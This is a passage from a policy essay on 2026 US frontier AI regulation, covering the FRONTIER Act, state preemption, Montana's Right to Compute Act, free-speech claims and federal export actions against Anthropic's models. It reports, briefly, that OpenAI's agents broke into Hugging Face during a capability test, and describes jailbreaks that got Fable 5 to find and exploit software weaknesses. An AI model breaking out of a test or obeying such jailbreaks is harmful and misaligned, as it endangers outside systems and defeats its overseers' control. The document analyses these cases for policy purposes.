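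This rule regulates development, but unlike a licence it puts the burden of proof on the government. The developer may proceed until the secretary issues an order, which the secretary must then justify at an expedited hearing. The bill also bars other federal officials from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Somebody worried about liberty should find this much easier to accept than a licence, because the state may interfere only for a stated reason, for a short time and subject to court review.

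The power would not have stopped the July breach. The bill's casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe are almost the same as SB 53's, and the breach was far below them. The government also could not have acted before it learned of the attack, which OpenAI itself was slow to notice. The bill's reporting duty might have worked better than SB 53's, because the summary lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, still wanted to add language on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

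The June draft would have prohibited AI companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of federal AI law, but the summary of the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains no such section. If Congress also preempted state law, it would need to preserve California's whistleblower protection.

### From a ban on state rules to a federal floor

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply their general laws. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to mean that existing state laws would survive.

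The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had judged the draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Both had objected to the breadth of the earlier preemption, so their change of mind suggests that narrowing preemption can win a federal rule wider support.

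In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. She may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes (Lau and colleagues). A summary she released on 19 November replaces the ban with floor preemption. The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

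On the same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

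Two other House bills would intervene more directly. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would create something close to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

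Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)), so the shutdown power would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

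Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats in January, when any House bill that has not passed will lapse. He also becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, and has said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. The new majorities therefore make a federal floor more likely than a ban on state rules, but Trump could veto either one. At the December panel, Fiefia had little confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect one either.

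### Whether differing state laws slow innovation

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow fifty versions of the same rule. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as the alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

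The differences between the existing state frontier laws seem to add little burden. A developer can do most of the compliance work once by meeting the strictest requirements. It can send much the same report of a critical safety incident to all three states by the shortest deadline that applies, and it can publish one safety framework that includes everything any of them requires.

More states may pass such laws, and their rules may overlap less. The following table assumes the same $2 million annual cost as before and the worst case, in which complying with one state's law doesn't help a company comply with another's.

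| States with their own rule | Annual cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 3 | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 50 | $100 million | 20% | 1% |

In the worst case, the smallest company with the full duties could still cope with three states' laws, but laws in all fifty would ruin it and only inconvenience its largest rivals. The patchwork objection is therefore mostly a prediction about what states will do next, and it would be serious if they wrote incompatible rules. They could do so unintentionally, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of states that count training compute differently.

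In the industry's best-known estimate, the CCIA calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate does not show what companies spend on compliance. Butler claims in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. That would not show that the laws place no burden on companies, because a company can comply with a law and still work more slowly or earn less because of it.

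Schruers gave a better example of conflict at the December panel. Some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so. Such differences can make a company withdraw a service from a state, and he expects small businesses to suffer most. But these laws regulate services that people already use, and the FRONTIER Act would leave them largely alone. It would preempt frontier laws whose heavier duties already exempt small businesses, so by the patchwork argument it would preempt the wrong laws.

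A better argument for federal law is that frontier development is a national matter. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's strict rule affects people in other states who had no vote on it, and a lax rule exposes them to the risk. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Floor preemption would only partly address that argument, since each state could still add duties for the same national model. It would also create disputes over which law is more protective. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but only when somebody had been injured, while federal law allowed 15 days and covered near misses, the state's deadline would be stricter but its coverage narrower. Unless Congress specified how to compare the two, a court would have to decide whether the state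 law survives.

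## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the free speech claims

While California, New York and Illinois were giving frontier developers new duties, Montana limited its own power to regulate computing. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025), writes the objection from liberty into law. Opponents of AI regulation also rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech against both Congress and the states.

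### The right and the test in Montana's act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources" from the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. It defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the definition covers both a family's laptop and a frontier developer's data centre.

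The act allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to a law. The interest must be of the highest order in protecting the public, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act gives four examples of such interests: requiring risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, addressing fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk is not among them, but the list is open-ended.

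If Montana copied SB 1047, the state could probably persuade a court that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that the law was demonstrably necessary before any model had caused such harm, and that a milder rule, such as screening DNA orders, would not be enough. A law like SB 53 would be more likely to survive a challenge, because it would require developers to publish a safety plan but still let them train whatever they like.

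The act's test applies to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The meaning of the quoted clause could greatly affect how many regulations the test covers. If the clause merely describes all such restrictions, every one of them faces the test. If it is a condition, a challenger must first prove that a restriction infringes one of those rights, and the test would not apply to many ordinary regulations.

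The act protects the use of computers as well as the building of AI, so it does not follow Perault's distinction between the two. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, promote right-to-compute laws. They regard Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk systems as an infringement because it would have burdened small businesses for using software. A Montana city that required bias audits like New York's might have to defend the requirement under the Montana act's test.

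Barkley and Chinault also imagine a state telling a family that its home server is so powerful that running it requires special approval, and they cite SB 1047 as a move in that direction. They accept that the bill was aimed at the largest developers, but fear the precedent. One A100 chip at full rated speed would need about 10,000 years to reach the bill's compute threshold, but the fear is reasonable to the extent that better algorithms would lead legislators to lower it.

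The act binds only the state and its local governments and does not override federal law. A later legislature could also repeal it by an ordinary vote.

### A risk policy after deployment

The act creates one duty concerning AI. An organisation that uses an AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy if the system makes or substantially influences "consequential" decisions. The policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

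This is a light duty. The organisation writes the policy after deploying the system, and the act sets no deadline or penalty and does not require anyone to check the policy. It also does not define "consequential decision". A model's developer has no duty unless it also runs the system.

An earlier version of Montana's bill required the organisation to be able to disable the AI system, and it let the government regulate only for compelling interests "in public health or safety". Legislators removed the shutdown requirement, which weakened the safeguard, and the limit to health and safety, which gave the government more grounds for regulating. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which urges Michigan to pass a similar law, still describes Montana's as having a shutdown mechanism.

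### Bills in other states and a lawsuit in Missoula

More states have considered right-to-compute bills than have enacted them. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers one that its *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes as inspired by Montana's. A New Hampshire bill reached the state Senate in 2026, but legislators sent it for further study and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The state's House had already killed a proposed constitutional amendment on the subject in January, after a committee voted 17 to 0 against it (FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June, but the full House had not passed it by August (FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*). South Carolina's bill went to a committee, and Gizmodo's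 *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho measure failed in committee.

Gizmodo reports that critics expect these laws to benefit mainly large corporations, by making it harder for towns to regulate their data centres. Vanderby (2026) reports in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* that local officials in Montana were already complaining in September 2026 that the act was hampering them.

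In October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of data centres to stop them expanding within the city. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre, sued the following month in what appears to be the act's first test in court. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026) reports that the company wants to put up another building, which it says would cause no noise, smell or other nuisance. The city answers that the act does not let data centre companies locate wherever they please. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

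CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, told MTPR (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026) that he agrees large data centres should be strictly regulated and only wants the city to treat small ones differently. The act does not distinguish between them by size. If CubCloud wins on the ground that zoning restricts its right to compute, a company with a data centre a thousand times larger could bring the same claim. A ruling would have little direct bearing on frontier models, but it would show how much proof Montana's courts demand before they accept a restriction as necessary.

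### Computer code as speech

The First Amendment claim rests on three cases from around 2000. The first two arose because the American government controlled exports of encryption software much as it controlled weapons.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. The panel held that Bernstein's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. It also held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed on speech before it happens, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and no court could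 review their decisions. The panel stressed that it was not deciding that all software is speech. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's ruling aside, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. Later courts may find the opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. Officials would let him export the programs in a printed book but not electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a court must weigh what the code can do, including any danger to national security. It sent the case back to a lower court because the export rules had changed.

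*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the least helpful of the three for developers. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order that barred him from posting it or linking to it. The law he had broken targeted what the program did to a DVD, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Such a law has to pass only an intermediate test, which requires that it serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than that interest requires.

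### From source code to training, weights and output

A developer that used these cases to challenge a rule on frontier AI would need to extend them in several ways. The argument differs for training a model, for publishing its parameters (its weights) and for what it produces.

Training is harder to describe as speech than the finished model or its output. An engineer who writes training code may be expressing ideas, as Bernstein was, but the licensing proposals restrict running that code on thousands of chips, not writing or publishing it. The developer could reply that training is how it produces something expressive, and that in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. That comparison works only if the model or its output is protected speech.

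Publishing weights looks more like what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do, because researchers share weights so that others can study a model and build on it. But weights are billions of numbers set by training, and no person wrote them or can read ideas in them as a programmer reads source code. The court in *Corley* protected even the machine-readable form of a program, which helps the developer. But if weights are like the DVD program in that case, the decision also lets a legislature restrict their publication because of what people can do with them, provided the restriction passes the intermediate test. A ban on publishing any large model would probably burden too much speech, while a ban limited to models that tests show could help people make biological weapons would be easier to defend.

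Output is the easiest to recognise as speech because a chatbot produces ordinary sentences, but courts would have to decide whose speech it is. A developer can argue that it shapes the answers through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that a social media company's choices about which posts to display can be expressive. But a developer cannot foresee most of its model's sentences and may disown many of them. Users also have a claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information. In 2025, early in a case about a teenager who had died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' rights.

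If a court accepts that a model's output is speech, a law that forbade a model to express some political opinion would almost certainly fail. A test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is harder to classify, because the model would help by giving information in words. The government would argue that it was regulating a capability, as in *Corley*, and the developer would argue that the government was regulating what the model may say. If the developer were right, the law would face strict scrutiny, though preventing mass death is about as compelling an interest as the government could offer.

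Courts that tolerate prior review of speech also require procedural safeguards: a short deadline, prompt access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. An open-ended licence to publish weights would have the faults that the panel found in *Bernstein*. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would avoid one of these faults by letting a developer proceed if the National Security Agency missed its deadline.

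### Duties to disclose and xAI's suit against California

Most of the state frontier laws require developers to publish more information and don't restrict what anyone may publish. This also raises a First Amendment question, because the state usually may not force people to speak. Businesses get less protection, however, when the state requires them to disclose facts about what they sell. Since a 1985 decision, courts have generally allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

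A duty to report the theft of a model's weights fits this description well. A safety framework fits it less well, because a developer has to give its own view of which risks are catastrophic and say how it would respond to them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would have compelled them to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer might make a similar argument against SB 53. California could answer that a company's plan for testing its own product is closer to a factory's safety manual than to a political opinion.

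xAI has brought such a challenge against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, which has been in force since January 2026. The company sued in December 2025, claiming that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. That was a preliminary ruling and did not settle whether the law is constitutional, but it left xAI with the duty to comply.

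The trade-secret claim shows that a disclosure rule can harm a developer without restricting its freedom to build. If a summary revealed which sources xAI had found most useful, its rivals could use the same ones. A legislature can limit this harm by requiring less detail or by having developers report to officials in confidence. It has no similar way to soften a ban on publishing model weights, because showing them only to officials is not publishing them.

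### Anthropic's suit over the supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in early 2026, before the June directive against its models, and did not concern a rule on AI development. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

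Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different statutes. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety. To win a retaliation case, a plaintiff generally has to show that its speech was protected and that the government took harmful action against it because of that speech. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic was likely to succeed and temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Neither ruling was final.

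Anthropic's statements about surveillance and weapons were ordinary speech, so the case does not depend on whether code or weights are speech. A developer could not use the same argument against a testing rule that applied equally to all its rivals, unless it could show that officials had singled it out.

The dispute still supports an objection to licensing. If the government will use its power as a customer against a developer that disagrees with it, it might also refuse that developer a licence, and it would be hard to show that a refusal on vague safety grounds was punishment. Dickinson's warning about selective enforcement applies here. But the government had many ways to hurt Anthropic without a licensing law, so the absence of such a law would not protect developers from retaliation. They would be safer with written criteria that a judge can compare with the government's decision.

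### Howard's argument about concentrated power

The First Amendment cases concern developers and users. Jeremy Howard, who compares AI models to word processors, worries more about everyone else. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replied to the paper in which Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for licensing.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee such a general tool will never do harm, so a regulator that insists on safety must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff would keep full access and could retrain the model, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. If AI becomes enormously powerful, a few companies and the officials who license them will have more power than anyone can check.

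Howard expects a struggle over that access. He predicts that criminals and hostile states will steal models, which are only files of numbers, and that rich organisations will train their own. He put the cost of training at about $100 million, while even the smallest company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest had $7 billion in annual revenue. He also expects ambitious people to seek jobs in the companies and on the licensing board. The law-abiding public, in his view, would have only the weakest tools. He would prefer to have models published so that many experts can find and counter threats. He would also regulate high-risk applications, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make organisations disclose when they connect AI to such places.

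He also poses a dilemma for supporters of licensing. Strict rules on development are unnecessary if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but if it turns out to be the most powerful technology in history, those rules hand it to a few people.

The argument is a serious objection to licences and bans on publication, but it has little force against the state frontier laws, which leave developers free to publish and give outsiders some information about what the companies are doing. A rule on internal deployment may reduce the danger Howard describes, because the advantage he fears is full access to an unreleased model.

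Howard wrote that models cannot cause harm without being used, so that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". That premise has since become harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of what they could do. Howard could call the test a use, but then a rule on use would have to govern how developers test their models, which he meant to leave unregulated.

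Howard's claim that restrictions will fail is also in some tension with his claim that they will concentrate power. If thieves can copy any model and share it for free, the licensed companies will not keep their lead for long. Howard answers that the copies will reach criminals and the well-connected first. That is plausible, but it describes a temporary advantage over the public, while his gravest warnings depend on lasting dominance.

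Publishing models does not distribute power as evenly as he hopes either. Most people cannot afford the hardware to run a frontier model. Open-weight models exist only because companies pay to train them and choose to release them, and those companies can keep their next models private.

The case for openness then depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. That case is good in software, because one person who finds a flaw can send the repair to everybody. It is weaker for a new pathogen, because one attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard's proposal to protect laboratories and DNA printers would help, and he is right that it would be far less intrusive than watching the world's computers. But those protections have to be in place before a dangerous model is published. In 2023 Howard thought there was time, and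 cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. No model at that time could have carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Freedom and the risks imposed on others

Supporters of development rules can reply, without appealing to distrust of the public, that freedom has never included a right to put other people in grave danger without their agreement. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of individual freedom, John Stuart Mill allowed the state to restrain people only to prevent harm to others, but he counted "a definite risk of damage" as well as damage itself. On this view, the state can restrain a developer before anyone is injured, just as it can stop a drunk driver before a crash.

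The reply cannot justify stopping every risky act, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw no obvious probability at which a risk begins to violate another person's rights. He suggested that a community that forbids someone a risky activity may owe that person compensation for the disadvantage. A subsidy for small developers that have to run expensive safety tests would follow the same principle.

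It also matters whether the people at risk share the benefits. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, whereas someone who keeps a dangerous reservoir imposes a risk that the neighbours do not return. He was writing about who should pay for an accident, but the distinction also helps here. Publishing an open-weight model gives the public something in exchange for the risk, but Hugging Face got nothing from OpenAI's tests.

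The size of the risk is still unsettled, and different ways of measuring it can suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose that publishing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people.

| Added chance of the attack each year | Expected deaths a year | Average added risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
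| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 in 800 billion |

Even in the first row, each person's risk of death is about 1 in 80 million a year, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for road accidents. An opponent of regulation can fairly say that people don't change how they live over a risk that small. A supporter can fairly reply that no one should be allowed to do something that would kill 100 people a year on average unless the benefits are large, and that 100,000 deaths at once would do damage that 100 scattered deaths would not. The table's figures are invented, and developers have no test that can determine which row their model belongs in.

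To justify a ban or a licence, supporters therefore need evidence that the model would make an attack appreciably more likely than it already is, given what criminals can find in a library or do with an older model, and that the rule would prevent much of the increase. Showing that a catastrophe is possible is not enough. A test in which novices with the model got much further towards a weapon than novices with a search engine would be the right kind of evidence. Requiring developers to run such a test needs much less justification, because it costs them money and causes some delay but leaves everyone free to publish a model that passes.

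Critics who rely on Howard's argument also have something to prove. They have to assume that AI will be powerful enough for its owners to dominate everyone else, but a model that powerful would also be dangerous if a criminal downloaded it. They therefore need to show either that concentration of power is the greater danger or that open access would help defenders more than attackers. A critic who thinks AI is an ordinary technology does not have to show this, but also cannot claim that a licence would give a few companies control over society.

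## The federal orders of 2026: release reviews without a licensing law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of its bills on frontier AI, and President Trump's administration maintained that it did not want to license models. Yet in June the administration had used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. It had also asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

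### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said in a Fox Business interview that the administration might issue an executive order on new models. He was in effect describing a licence when he said they would be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The administration was worried about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

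The order officials drafted was much milder. Developers could choose to give the government a model up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

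Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump shortly before the postponement, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Both reportedly opposed the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026)). Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

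On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, with the 90 days cut to 30. Under this order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of each model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access. The developer and officials together choose "trusted partners", such as power companies, to receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers get it. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with the industry.

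The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to these partners. The order does not limit how long the partners may have it before the public does, so the total wait could exceed 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" new licensing (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). But the text only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licence. They keep any powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

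### The export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

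The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to the National Law Review, there is no known earlier case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

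Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats the release as an export to the engineer's home country. Commerce relied on this "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners in the United States.

It is doubtful that the deemed-export rule applies to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule requires a release of technology, and a customer who types a question never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes work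 out the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying has not usually been enough to bring something under the rule.

The regulation that Commerce cited is also an odd choice. It deals with military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while the letter also covered foreigners from allied countries.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority more plausible. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. However, the letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein also mentions that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests the law did not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech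 challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### The dispute over the danger

The letter did not describe the danger in detail. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

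Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports further tests. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a weakness. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, but they are specific enough for someone else to check.

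Britain's AI Security Institute gave officials a better reason to worry about Fable 5 than Amazon's report, which prompted the directive but looks weak on Anthropic's evidence. Three days before the directive, the head of the institute's testing team wrote that the team had got harmful answers from Fable 5 within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes make it carry out several steps of an attack (SiliconANGLE (2026)). He called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found one, which is consistent with his account.

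The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests, and says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

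Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by shutting the models down.

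The settlement also made the model less useful, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The interruption itself affected businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products. Representative Lofgren had feared this kind of shutdown under SB 1047, but the federal government caused it without a law on AI development. Other Anthropic models stayed available, which limited the harm for businesses that could switch to them.

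### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a domestic developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

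OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. About 20 partners were to get access, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving it "customer by customer" (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

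Officials disagreed about whether the government had approved releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A week later, when journalists reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

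The official was right about the June order, and OpenAI also called its preview voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival to withdraw a model. A developer in that position would have to consider the risk of a similar letter before refusing a request, even if nobody mentioned one. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. Axios's source said the company had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic had to withdraw its model, so its cooperation may have been partly willing.

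### Whether unwritten permission is worse than a licence

Londoño (2026), a libertarian opponent of licensing, argued in July that this arrangement could be worse than the licence he had feared. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, he wrote that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. He still thinks an FDA for AI would be a bad idea. But a law passed by Congress would at least define what officials may do, make them publish their reasons and let developers appeal. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about Amazon's part from the press.

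Londoño overstates how well a formal process protects companies. He writes that the FDA's process guarantees due process, but he also accuses the agency of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons. A licence would apply to every covered model, whereas the informal restrictions in June affected two developers and each lasted less than three weeks. An opponent of regulation could reasonably prefer occasional arbitrary interventions to a permanent requirement, as long as the interventions remain few.

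He also claims that developers who do not submit to voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The case of Fable 5 suggests a different problem, because Anthropic lost access to its market even though, by its account, the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. With published criteria, developers could know before launch what they had to show, which even a cooperative developer could not know in June.

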